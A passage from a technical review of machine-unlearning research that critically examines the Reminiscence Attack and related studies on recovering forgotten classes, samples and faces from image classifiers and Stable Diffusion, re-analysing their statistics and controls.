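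There may be better output-based attacks for classes than these two. LiRA uses only the probability of the true class. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) introduced MIA-NN, a test that uses the probability a model gives to the remaining class most similar to the forgotten one. Similarity between classes affects a retrained model's outputs on images of a missing class, and an approximate method may not reproduce that pattern. Xiao and colleagues did not compare their attack with a test like this, so their results may overstate how much an attacker gains from fine-tuning.

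### Accuracy does not predict the leak

Developers usually judge unlearning by comparing the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's on test, forgotten and retained images. Random labelling looks almost perfect by this standard. On CIFAR-20, its test accuracy was 50.7%, against 51.3% for the retrained model. Both are low, probably because test images from the six missing classes count as errors. Both models scored 0% on the forgotten class, and random labelling scored 99.98% on the retained data, against 99.99% for the retrained model. Random labelling took 26 seconds, while retraining took half an hour. The standard membership test also gave the same result for both, 1.7%. Yet the Reminiscence Attack had its highest score, 95.5%, against random labelling.

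The Tug-of-War score, which comes from the researchers behind RUM, combines the three accuracies into one number. Xiao and colleagues define it as

ToW = product over the three accuracies of (1 − |unlearned − retrained| / retrained)

so that 1 is a perfect match. This formula breaks down for a removed class, because the retrained model's accuracy on that class is 0 and the formula divides by it. Using the plain difference in place of the ratio avoids the problem. On CIFAR-20, that gives 0.999 for l1 sparsity and 0.994 for random labelling, the two best scores among the ten methods. The attack did worst against l1 sparsity and best against random labelling, so a developer who relied on this score would see almost no difference between the safest choice and the most exposed one.

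### Clusters in the hidden layers do

Xiao and colleagues found a better predictor in the features that the hidden layers compute for each image. They took three measurements of the forgotten class:

- Variance is the average squared distance of its images from their centre, so a low value means a tight cluster.
- The silhouette score compares each image's distance to the rest of its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means a distinct cluster.
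- Overlap measures how far the class's region in feature space coincides with the regions of other classes.

They then combined the differences from the retrained model as the Tug-of-War score does. The attack was more accurate when the mismatch was larger, with a correlation of 0.88.

This correlation strongly supports the idea that the model relearns a class quickly because its images still form a group, but the exact value is uncertain. With about a dozen models, sampling error alone would allow a true correlation anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.97. Xiao and colleagues also appear to have measured variance on t-SNE maps, which flatten the features into two dimensions. These maps keep neighbours together but distort the distances that variance depends on.

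Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, using the full features. They froze the hidden layers of unlearned models and trained a new output layer, called a linear probe, on images of every class, including the forgotten one. On CIFAR-10, random labelling cut accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%, but the probe restored it to 92.5%, close to the original model's 94.0%. When they tracked the removal of the airplane class step by step, the model's accuracy on airplanes dropped to zero almost at once, while the probe's accuracy stayed high throughout.

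They also repeated the unlearning with the hidden layers locked, so that only the output layer could change. Random labelling still reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the retained ones. This model passed the usual accuracy test even though its features were identical to the original model's.

Other work supports this. *DECAF* (2026) reports that the features of forgotten images often stay tightly clustered even when the model misclassifies the images, and *Erase at the Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the features of unlearned models remained very similar to the original model's. Xiao and colleagues suspect that random labelling mainly changes parameters near the output layer. That would also explain the high scores against SalUn and RUM, which they describe as optimised versions of random labelling. Because these methods are related, the ten rows of the table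 are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

### How far to trust the numbers

A high attack score doesn't always indicate a hidden residual. After influence unlearning on CIFAR-20, the model still classified 95.0% of the "forgotten" images correctly, so the attack's 89.0% reflects failed unlearning that anyone could have detected by testing the model on a few of those images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that influence unlearning and boundary unlearning work poorly on vision transformers. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative, because accuracy on the forgotten class was down to 0.4% and the attack still scored 89.2%. Even there, LiRA scored nearly as high using the model's outputs.

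The number of test cases is also uncertain. With 50 forgotten classes, the TPR could only move in steps of two points. Almost all the reported TPRs are instead multiples of 6.25%, or one in 16. All the CIFAR-20 accuracies for the Reminiscence Attack fit 16 forgotten and 74 unseen classes. For random labelling, for example, 15 of 16 forgotten classes caught and 72 of 74 unseen ones cleared gives

(93.75% + 97.30%) / 2 = 95.52%

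which is exactly the reported figure. The total of 90 is 30% of the 300 verdicts, so Xiao and colleagues may have used the other 210 to set the cut-off and kept these for the test. That would be sound practice, but they do not describe it. Three results on CIFAR-100, for random labelling, influence unlearning and boundary unlearning, do not fit this pattern and may be averages over several runs.

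If there were only 16 forgotten classes, each one accounts for 3.1 points of balanced accuracy, and catching 15 of them is compatible with a true detection rate from about 70% to nearly 100%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, as does LiRA's lead against SCRUB on CIFAR-100.

The larger differences between methods are more reliable. Against SCRUB on CIFAR-20, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% and a TPR of 31.3% at an FPR of 0.1. The only counts that fit both figures are 14 of 16 forgotten classes caught and 37 of 74 unseen classes wrongly flagged. Against random labelling, the attack wrongly flagged two unseen classes. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, although CIFAR-20 has only 20 classes, so the same ones must have come up repeatedly across 50 trials.

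A small test also cannot measure rare errors. With 74 unseen classes, the lowest FPR above zero is 1.4%, and even with 250 it would be 0.4%. Someone trying to find one deleted person among thousands of candidates would need to know how the attack performs at much lower rates, which these experiments cannot show.

### What "1.90 times" means

Xiao and colleagues report that their attack is up to 1.90 times as accurate as earlier ones on classes. The figure probably comes from random labelling on CIFAR-20, where their attack scored 95.5% and LiRA scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Even a perfect attack would be only twice as accurate as guessing, so 1.90 is close to the maximum, but it is of little use for comparing working attacks. The ratio is 1.56 against MIA-UP, the stronger rival in that test.

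LiRA's score of 50.0% may also reflect a badly chosen cut-off. In the same test, LiRA identified 31.3% of forgotten classes at an FPR of 0.1. A cut-off at that point would have given it a balanced accuracy of at least (31.3% + 90%)/2, or about 60.6%. The 31.3% may have been luck, since LiRA had the same TPR against the retrained model, where there was nothing to find. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It was 0.98 for the Reminiscence Attack, 0.69 for MIA-UP and 0.60 for LiRA. The Reminiscence Attack has a large advantage against random labelling by any of these measures, but the ratio is a poor way to express it.

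### Independent tests of class recovery

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of the Reminiscence Attack. The closest check is Dehghani and colleagues' test, which retrains only the output layer on artificial features and then measures accuracy on real images of the forgotten class. They applied it to ten unlearning methods, six of which also appear in the benchmark above. The table shows the average accuracy on the forgotten class after their test, for ResNet-18 models with one class removed. The last column repeats the Reminiscence Attack's balanced accuracy on CIFAR-100, also with ResNet-18. The two scores use different scales, so the reference point for each is the first row of its own column.

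| Method | Recovered accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Recovered accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ReA, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (control) | 32.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Random labelling | 71.6% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Boundary unlearning | 70.5% | 82.0% | 84.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 64.9% | 60.2% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 81.3% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0% | 33.5% | 86.3% |

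A control model that had never seen the class reached 46.7% on CIFAR-100 after the same treatment, so recovery of that size is not evidence that an unlearned model retained information about the class.

Both tests find a clear leak after random labelling and boundary unlearning, and a smaller one after gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, these models still classified 8% to 13% of the forgotten class correctly, so part of each leak was visible beforehand. The tests disagree about the other three methods. Fine-tuning appears highly vulnerable to the Reminiscence Attack, but no more vulnerable than retraining in Dehghani and colleagues' test. The results for SalUn conflict in the same way on CIFAR-100, but not on CIFAR-10. SCRUB is among the more resistant methods in one test, but the forgotten class is easy to recover in the other.

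One possible reason for the difference is that Dehghani and colleagues change only the output layer, while the Reminiscence Attack trains the whole network on real images and could pick up traces in earlier layers. However, that would not explain why SCRUB did worse in the test limited to the output layer. The results also vary by dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, random labelling was the only one of these six methods to end up above retraining, at 49.6% against 39.4%.

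The number of classes removed can reverse the ranking. When Dehghani and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes together, fine-tuning was the most exposed of the nine methods they tested, with 60.5% recovered, while SCRUB and the retrained model stayed at 0%. The results for fine-tuning and SCRUB are consistent with those of the Reminiscence Attack. But Dehghani and colleagues consider this version of their test more fragile because it requires guessing which artificial features belong to which forgotten class.

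Linear probe results also need to be compared with a retrained model. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the probe reached 77.4% on a retrained model, so the 92.5% after random labelling and 92.6% after SalUn suggest that some information about the forgotten class remained, while SCRUB's 74.8% does not. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored highest, at 85.2%, compared with 79.0% after random labelling and 75.0% for the original model. General-purpose features were evidently enough to recognise the missing class. When ten classes were removed, random labelling again scored higher than retraining, at 72.1% against 60.9%.

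This makes some published recoveries hard to interpret. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that probes on CIFAR-10 recovered 74.7% and 70.2% of a forgotten class from two models whose accuracy on it was zero. Both figures are lower than the one Gao and colleagues got from a retrained model, although the training set-ups may differ.

Gao and colleagues also reject relearning time as a measure of unlearning, because performance on forgotten data is so easy to restore. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) nevertheless scores image classifiers by how long they take to relearn, a measure close to the resonance index. It also proposes unlearning methods that lengthen this delay, but they did slightly worse than their competitors against membership inference, so slow relearning does not guarantee that the outputs are safe.

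The groups may disagree about fine-tuning because they ran it differently, since the result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. After Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their models, the models got less than 1% of the forgotten class right. Gao and colleagues' models still got 47.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 53.2% on CIFAR-100, so fine-tuning had barely made them forget the class. In Zhang and colleagues' recovery experiment, however, fine-tuning was the only method that stayed close to retraining. The benchmark's 86% and 87% therefore describe fine-tuning with one group's settings, and an owner who uses different settings would have to run the attack again.

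## Detecting single forgotten samples

The class attack assumes that all the suspected images have the same history, either forgotten or new to the model. It fails when the owner has removed single images scattered across the classes. The suspected images then include some that were in the training set and some that were not, and training on them together would lower the loss on all of them. Testing them one at a time wouldn't help much, because the model often already classifies single forgotten images correctly, which leaves no training steps to count.

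Xiao and colleagues train the unlearned model on retained data and check how its confidence on the suspected images changes. If an image was once in the training set, the model's confidence on it should rise more than on a comparable image that was never in the set.

### Two rounds of scoring

An outside attacker usually doesn't know which images the owner retained, so the procedure begins by guessing:

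1. Collect a pool of labelled images that includes retained, forgotten and test images, without knowing which are which.
2. Score every image in the pool with LiRA, which compares the model's confidence with that of shadow models trained with and without the image.
3. Take the 20,000 images with the highest scores. This is the pseudo-retained set, a stand-in for the retained data.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the unlearned model on this set for five epochs (full passes through the data), at a tenth of the original learning rate.
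5. Score the suspected images again with LiRA, this time using the fine-tuned copy.

The pseudo-retained set is the attack's reference data. Its images belong to classes the model recognizes, so the attacker can train on their labels without the logit constraint. Xiao and colleagues chose LiRA over MIA-UP because MIA-UP requires the attacker to know the unlearning method. They also found that the sample attack is much less sensitive to the learning rate than the class attack, so a single small rate is enough.

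### Pseudo-convergence

Training has converged when further steps barely lower the loss. Xiao and colleagues argue that many unlearned models only appear to have converged, which they call pseudo-convergence. Such a model can match the retrained model's accuracy on forgotten images while its parameters are still on a steep slope of the loss landscape.

Accuracy on the retained data supports this. After a random 10% of CIFAR-20 was removed, the retrained model classified 99.99% of the retained images correctly, compared with 80.7% after gradient ascent and 76.6% after SCRUB. Both unlearned models therefore still had a lot of accuracy to regain on data they were supposed to keep.

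Fine-tuning on retained data moves the model down that slope, towards the same nearby region that the class attack exploits, where the loss is low for both retained and forgotten images. The training that created this region did not use test images, so their loss should change less. Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 model unlearned with gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on retained data sharply lowered the loss on forgotten images and left the loss on test images stable.

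For example, suppose the unlearned model gives the true class a probability of 70% for both a forgotten image and a test image. Suppose also that, on LiRA's scale, the shadow models average 4 for members and 1 for non-members, with a standard deviation of 1. The 70% converts to 0.85, which is about 140 times likelier for a non-member, so LiRA misses the forgotten image. If fine-tuning raises the forgotten image's probability to 95% and the test image's to only 72%, the forgotten image's value becomes 2.94, which is 3.8 times likelier for a member. The test image's value is still about 100 times likelier for a non-member.

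Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues provide independent evidence for the mechanism in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They removed 500 atypical airplane images from CIFAR-10 classifiers, choosing images that models tend to misclassify unless trained on them. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random labelling, cut accuracy on these images to around 50% or below. Fine-tuning on the retained data alone then raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the images stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning.

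They also tested whether the unlearned models were still in the same low-loss region as the original, by blending each model's parameters with the original's in varying proportions and measuring the accuracy of each blend. They found no barrier of high loss between the original and the SCRUB model, but they did find one between the original and the retrained model. Methods that moved the parameters further from the original, such as l1 sparsity, generally resisted recovery better.

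### Results on random samples

Xiao and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images and tested whether each attack could tell the removed images from test images. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-20. The table gives balanced accuracies in percent, and "ReA" again stands for the Reminiscence Attack.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10: ReA | LiRA | MIA-UP | CIFAR-20: ReA | LiRA | MIA-UP |
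|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (control) | 50.3 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 57.9 | 53.6 | 52.5 | 75.3 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 72.9 | 61.8 | 57.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 58.4 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 72.7 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| SCRUB | 51.6 | 50.9 | 50.3 | 63.3 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| SFRon | 52.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 61.7 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| l1 sparsity | 51.2 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 52.8 |
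| Random labelling | 52.2 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.4 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| SalUn | 53.4 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 52.0 |
| RUM | 51.2 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 51.4 |

On CIFAR-20, the extra training helped against every unlearning method, by an average of 4.9 points over LiRA alone. The largest gain was 11.1 points, against gradient ascent, where the TPR at 0.1 FPR rose from 24.8% to 44.0%. Xiao and colleagues say their sample attack is up to 1.12 times as accurate as earlier ones. That matches the ratio for influence unlearning, but their figures for gradient ascent give a ratio of 1.18.

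The ranking differs sharply from that of the class attack. Random labelling and SalUn were the most exposed methods in the CIFAR-20 class test but are among the safest here. Gradient ascent ranks as more exposed here than in the class test. This makes sense if the two attacks detect different residuals. The class attack works better when forgotten images still form a group in the hidden layers, and the sample attack works better when the model has not finished converging. The four methods with the lowest accuracy on the retained CIFAR-20 images also have the highest attack scores.

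The score of 75.3% against Fisher forgetting is the least surprising, because the method had removed almost nothing. The model still classified 88.2% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 88.1% of retained images and 60.2% of test images. An attacker who flagged every correctly classified image as forgotten would therefore have a balanced accuracy of 64.0%. Against gradient ascent, the same rule gives only 56.8%, so the score of 72.9% there is better evidence that the model retains information about the forgotten images that its accuracy doesn't reveal.

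### Why CIFAR-10 shows so little

On CIFAR-10, the attack clearly beat guessing only against Fisher forgetting, influence unlearning and gradient ascent. The spacing between nearly all the reported figures is consistent with a test on 500 forgotten and 500 test images. With that many images, chance alone can shift balanced accuracy by about three points in either direction, and the attack's accuracy against six of the ten methods was within that range of 50%. Among those six, its TPR at 0.1 FPR exceeded the 10% expected from guessing only against SFRon.

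Forgotten samples are harder to detect on CIFAR-10 partly because the retrained model already classifies 89.0% of its test images correctly, compared with 69.2% on CIFAR-20. Even if fine-tuning made the unlearned model classify every forgotten image correctly, flagging every correctly classified image as forgotten would give a balanced accuracy of only about 55% on CIFAR-10, but 65% on CIFAR-20. LiRA can do better by using the model's confidence, but it starts from a smaller difference between forgotten and test images on CIFAR-10.

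Choosing the forgotten samples at random also affects the results. Siddiqui and colleagues found that randomly chosen images are mostly typical ones, which a retrained model gets right anyway, and that unlearning methods differ little on these images. The striking recoveries came from atypical images. Average leakage can therefore be low even when a few people with unusual data are seriously exposed. Xiao and colleagues did not test their attack on atypical images separately.

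Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found the same unevenness with membership inference. Some unlearning methods made certain forgotten samples harder to detect and others easier. The researchers explain that models unlearn different samples at different rates, so no single stopping point protects all of them equally. Two leading methods also increased leakage for more than half of the retained samples.

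### Regained accuracy and the size of the leak

Xiao and colleagues measured the residual by how much accuracy on the forgotten images rose during the fine-tuning. Methods with a larger rise leaked more (correlation 0.87). The gradient ascent model regained 14.85 percentage points, while a model unlearned with their own defence regained 1.26.

This supports the explanation from pseudo-convergence, but less strongly than the correlation suggests. The second LiRA score depends on the model's confidence in the true class of each forgotten image, and accuracy on those images rises with that confidence. The correlation is therefore partly between the attack and the signal it uses. Regained accuracy also doesn't measure what was already visible beforehand. The Fisher forgetting model could regain at most 11.8 points on CIFAR-20, less than the gradient ascent model did, yet it leaked more.

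The AUCs that Xiao and colleagues report for CIFAR-20 also seem too low for the accuracies they report. The AUCs are 0.65 against Fisher forgetting and 0.64 against gradient ascent, while the best balanced accuracies are 75.3% and 72.9%, respectively. If a higher score always means stronger evidence of membership, the AUC cannot be lower than the best balanced accuracy. The AUCs would fit the CIFAR-10 accuracies better, so the curves may be mislabeled.

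### A stronger rival that nobody tried

Standard LiRA tests whether a sample was in the training set, but a forgotten sample was in the training set and was then unlearned. Hayes and colleagues adapt LiRA by applying the unlearning method to the shadow models as well. For each sample, the attacker compares models that learned and then unlearned it with models that never had it. This attack was considerably stronger than attacks that use one rule for all samples, which most unlearning papers had relied on.

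Xiao and colleagues did not include the adapted LiRA in their comparison. MIA-UP also imitates the unlearning, but it trains one classifier for all samples. Fine-tuning might have a smaller advantage over the adapted LiRA, which an attacker could use only if they knew the unlearning method. Combining the two might work better than either alone.

### What the attacker must already have

The attack requires the model's parameters, enough knowledge of its training to build shadow models, and a pool that already contains much of the training data. Few outsiders have all three. An organisation that supplied part of the data might have such a pool, and the model's owner certainly does. An owner auditing the model can skip the first round of scoring and fine-tune on the real retained data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes tests for evaluating unlearning from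 attacks under realistic limits, such as seeing only the model's outputs. By that standard, the sample attack is closer to an evaluation test.

Xiao and colleagues do not report how much of the pool was retained data. If they used all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, 75% of the pool would be retained, 8% forgotten and 17% test images. Even 20,000 images chosen at random would then give a fairly good pseudo-retained set. A real attacker might have 60,000 candidates of which only 6,000 were in the training set. Even with perfect scoring, at least 14,000 of the 20,000 images chosen would come from outside the training set.

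A high score also doesn't show that anyone deleted the image, because retained images should score high as well. The experiments compare forgotten images only with test images. In a pool that also contains retained images, the attacker learns that an image was probably in the training set at some point, but would need other evidence to tell whether the owner later removed it.

### Errors that confirm themselves

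If LiRA misclassifies a test image as a member in the first round, the image goes into the pseudo-retained set and the attacker trains the model on it for five epochs. This makes the model more confident about the image, so the second score is more likely to be wrong too. The model also becomes more confident about forgotten images in the set, which helps the attack. For any image in the set, the second score is therefore not an independent check on the first.

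An attacker could avoid this by splitting the pool in two, fine-tuning on the confident images from one half and scoring only the other. Xiao and colleagues do not describe such a split, vary the size of the pseudo-retained set, or report what share of it was really retained data.

Wrong images also weaken the recovery. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on test images instead of retained ones, accuracy on the forgotten images rose less. The quality of the first round therefore matters, and may be worse outside the laboratory. Jebreel and colleagues found that common measures against overfitting, such as stronger data augmentation, substantially weaken LiRA. But they also found that LiRA's ranking of samples is more stable between training runs than the sets it flags at strict thresholds. This may help the attacker, because the ranking determines the top 20,000.

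### Without the parameters

An attacker who can only query the model cannot fine-tune it, so the method reduces to a single round of LiRA. On CIFAR-10 this lowers performance by only 1.7 points on average, because fine-tuning added little there. Xiao and colleagues did not try the sample attack on substitute models like those in their query-only class tests. Those substitutes were probably too rough to preserve small differences in confidence about individual photographs.

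## Detecting a forgotten face in an image generator

The models in the experiments so far only label pictures. Xiao and colleagues also attacked Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts, after making it forget one person's face. Researchers call this concept unlearning. A concept is anything a prompt can ask for, such as a person, an object or a painting style. Here the attacker targets a forgotten person instead of a forgotten class.

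### Teaching a generator a face and removing it

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. To train such a model, developers add noise to real pictures and have a network predict the noise they added. DreamBooth is a way of fine-tuning the finished model on a few photographs so that it can draw a particular person. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, describe the procedure. The user pairs the photographs with a prompt containing a rare word, such as "a photo of sks person", and trains on a loss with two parts:

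L = ‖ε − ε̂(x, c)‖² + λ·‖ε′ − ε̂(x′, c′)‖²

In the first part, x is a noisy photograph of the person, c is the prompt, ε is the noise the user added and ε̂ is the model's prediction of it. In the second, x′ is a noisy version of a picture that the model generated before the fine-tuning from the general prompt c′, "a photo of person". This second part keeps the model from drawing the new face whenever a prompt mentions a person, and λ sets its weight. It serves much the same purpose as the logit constraint, but its reference data are the generator's own pictures.

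Xiao and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach Stable Diffusion the faces of two people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, and gave each a name, as in "a photo of Laura". They then unlearned one and kept the other. Their control was a retrained model. Retraining took under 16 minutes, so it must have repeated only the DreamBooth stage and not Stable Diffusion's original training, which may well have included pictures of the same celebrities. The unlearned models had the same original training, so the comparison is still fair, but a truly private face might take longer to learn.

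The researchers tested three existing unlearning methods. SalUn changes the name in the training prompts, for example by using "This is a photo of James". If that means pairing the forgotten photographs with a new name, the model continues to train on the face. SFRon works much as it does on classifiers. Meta-Unlearning was designed to prevent relearning by making the forgotten concept harder to rebuild from related ones, in this case "a photo of a woman".

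### Measuring whether a picture shows the person

Le and colleagues judge DreamBooth pictures with identity score matching. A face-recognition network called ArcFace turns each face into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The score is the cosine similarity between the generated face's embedding and the average embedding of the person's real photographs. Unrelated faces score around 0.

*Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (2025) gives pictures with no detectable face a score of zero. If half of a model's pictures score 0.7 and the rest have no detectable face, the average is 0.35 under this rule, but 0.7 if the tester leaves those pictures out. Xiao and colleagues do not say which rule they follow.

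Two other results help interpret the scores. Le and colleagues found that ordinary DreamBooth models averaged 0.68 on CelebA-HQ faces with the training prompt, and 0.44 when the prompt asked for "a dslr portrait" instead. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (Tok, 2026) found that with a cut-off of 0.1465, only 1% of pairs of different people would wrongly count as a match. The cut-off depends on the version of ArcFace and on the photographs, so it is only a rough guide here.

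By that guide, the existing methods had not removed the face. The SFRon model scored 0.50 on the forgotten person's old prompt, SalUn 0.49 and Meta-Unlearning 0.37, while the retrained model scored 0.13. A model owner with a face recogniser could have found this out without any attack.

Tok shows how easily this can happen when unlearning replaces one face with another. The experiments used Arc2Face, a generator that takes a face embedding instead of a text prompt. A small added component, the adapter, changed the embedding of the person to be forgotten into someone else's before it reached the generator. The test covered 30 people with unusually close lookalikes. When the replacement was the closest lookalike, 52% of the pictures still matched the original person, but none did when it was the least similar of the three nearest lookalikes. The generator's own parameters stayed the same, so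 anyone who had them could remove the adapter and get the face back.

### The attack

The attacker needs the unlearned model's parameters, which is a realistic assumption for Stable Diffusion because its parameters are public and people often share their fine-tuned versions. The attacker also needs four public photographs of the suspected person, which, unlike the images in the classifier experiments, need not be the ones the owner used. The attacker does not know the forgotten prompt and makes up a name. The procedure is:

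1. Copy the unlearned model.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the four photographs, with a prompt that contains an arbitrary name such as Emily. The learning rate is ten times the one used to teach the model the faces.
3. Generate pictures from that prompt as training goes on, and compute their identity score.
4. Stop when the score passes 0.70, or after 100 steps, and record the number of steps as the resonance index.

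The attack uses no reference data, because Xiao and colleagues found that the suspected person's photographs were enough to tell forgotten people from unfamiliar ones. This makes sense, since a generator cannot take the classifier's shortcut of giving every image the same label. Even if it draws the same face for every prompt, it has to learn to draw that face before it can pass the threshold. But the researchers give no figures for unfamiliar people and did not try the attack with reference data, which might have widened the gap between the two groups.

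### Only the speed is evidence

| Model | Score with the old prompt, before the attack | Steps to pass 0.70 | Score when the attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (control) | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 65 ± 10 | 0.71 |
| Meta-Unlearning | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 45 ± 10 | 0.71 |
| SFRon | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 40 ± 5 | 0.79 |
| SalUn | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 20 ± 5 | 0.77 |

The retrained model also passes the threshold. It produces a convincing likeness after about 65 steps, even though its DreamBooth training did not include the person's photographs. This is unsurprising, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a generator a new face from a few photographs. A good likeness at the end of the attack therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on the face before. The evidence of earlier training is that the SalUn model passed the threshold in less than a third as many steps.

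An outside attacker has no retrained model, so they would have to use several strangers' faces for comparison, much as the class attack uses unseen classes.

The sample is very small, with one model and two people, only one of them forgotten. Xiao and colleagues do not say how many times they ran the attack. The spreads in the table are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs, which would capture chance in the training but not differences between people. SalUn's 20 ± 5 steps are far from the control's 65 ± 10, but Meta-Unlearning's 45 ± 10 are much less clearly different, since the two ranges meet at 55. Xiao and colleagues give no balanced accuracy or false-positive rate for faces, so it is unknown how often the attack would wrongly indicate that an owner had deleted a person who was never in the training data.

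The step counts are also coarse, because the original figures are in units of ten steps. This suggests that the researchers checked the score only that often, which would explain why SalUn and SFRon overshot the threshold by so much. The text gives SFRon's index as 10, while the results table gives 40. The table seems more reliable, because the text also gives the control's 65 as 70.

### Did the forgotten face have a head start?

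The models started from different scores. If the attack began from the scores in the table, SalUn had to gain only 0.21 to reach 0.70, while the retrained model had to gain 0.57. The average gain per step would then be 0.014 for SalUn, 0.009 for the retrained model, 0.008 for Meta-Unlearning and 0.007 for SFRon. On this calculation, only SalUn relearned the face faster than the retrained model. Meta-Unlearning and SFRon would have reached 0.70 in fewer steps than the retrained model only because they had forgotten less.

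But those starting scores come from the old prompt, and the attacker uses a different name. A second attack in the same experiment, UnlearnDiffAtk, also assumed an attacker who did not know the old prompt. It leaves the parameters alone and searches for extra words to add to a prompt so that the forgotten concept reappears. After 100 steps it had failed against every model, with the SalUn model's pictures scoring 0.10 and the retrained model's 0.18. This suggests that the SalUn model rarely draws the person unless someone uses the right name, so its head start under a new name was probably small, which makes its fast relearning more meaningful. The score under the attacker's own prompt before the first step would have measured that head start directly, but it was not reported.

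### Restoring forgotten objects

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, also fine-tune unlearned versions of Stable Diffusion on a few examples, but with a different aim. They want to restore the model's ability to draw something, and to use the ease of doing so as a test of how deeply a method forgets. Their objects were parachutes, churches and garbage trucks. Their method, MemoRa, works as follows:

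1. Take six pictures of the forgotten object and run the unlearned model's drawing process backwards on them, which turns each into a partly noisy version.
2. Blend pairs of these noisy versions in varying proportions and let the model finish the pictures, which expands the set to 33.
3. Train a small add-on to the model on these pictures for 500 steps, with a prompt such as "a photo of the parachute". The original parameters stay fixed.
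4. Generate pictures from 50 new prompts about the object and have an image classifier count how many show it.

The result is a knowledge recovery score:

score = (success after MemoRa − success after unlearning) / (success of the original model − success after unlearning)

The table shows the success rates before and after MemoRa, with the recovery score in brackets. After SalUn, for example, 8% of the pictures showed a parachute. MemoRa raised this to 86%, and the original model's rate was 100%, so the recovery score is (86 − 8)/(100 − 8), or 85%.

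| Unlearning method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 8% to 86% (85%) | 10% to 66% (62%) | 2% to 52% (51%) |
| ESD | 6% to 82% (81%) | 14% to 76% (72%) | 2% to 50% (49%) |
| EraseDiff | 4% to 54% (52%) | 6% to 54% (51%) | 6% to 22% (17%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% to 6% (4%) | 0% to 18% (18%) | 0% to 8% (8%) |
| ScissorHands | 2% to 2% (0%) | 0% to 2% (2%) | 0% to 0% (0%) |

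SalUn is easy to reverse here as well, although how easy depends on the object. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against hostile prompts, was much harder to reverse and hardly affected the quality of other pictures. ScissorHands was the hardest to reverse, but it made pictures much worse. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better, the original model scored 17 and the ScissorHands models scored between 69 and 106. These models may fail to relearn parachutes because they have trouble generating pictures of anything.

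UnlearnDiffAtk failed on faces but did much better on objects: it made the SalUn model generate parachutes with 66% of the prompts. Those prompts were already about parachutes, whereas the attacker looking for a face did not know what to ask for.

Unlike the resonance index for faces, the recovery score accounts for how much each method had suppressed in the first place. For example, on parachutes, MemoRa raised one method not in the table from 52% to 96% and another from 26% to 74%. The second gain is larger, but it restored only 65% of what the model had lost, compared with 92% for the first. However, the score measures how much comes back after a fixed amount of training, not how fast.

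The experiment also lacks a control model that was never trained on the object. Polowczyk and colleagues compare each restored model only with the original, which was trained on it. Small add-ons of this kind are commonly used to teach generators new things, so some of the recovery may be ordinary learning from the 33 pictures. The poor results on AdvUnlearn show that 500 steps are not enough to teach parachutes to every model, but AdvUnlearn trains models to resist recovery, so its models can't replace a control that was never trained on parachutes. A real control would require retraining Stable Diffusion from scratch without any parachutes. It would take much less computation to teach the model a newly invented object in the same way and test it after 500 steps.

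Smaller generators are practical to retrain without the forgotten images, so the retrained model can serve as a control. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) fine-tuned unlearned and retrained models on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and compared how much more often each then generated the forgotten class. With male faces as the forgotten class, the increase was 1.33 to 1.53 times as large in the unlearned models as in the retrained one. With the handwritten digit 1, it was 0.26 to 0.29 times as large for the four methods that left the other pictures intact. Each figure comes from a single run with 128 generated pictures.

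Mandal and Gottwald take the slow return of the digit as a sign that the models really had forgotten it. But a model that relearns a digit at about a quarter of the normal rate still differs measurably from one that never saw it. An attacker who knows the normal rate could treat unusually slow relearning, as well as fast relearning, as a trace of the deletion.

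## Recovering which class forgotten images belonged to

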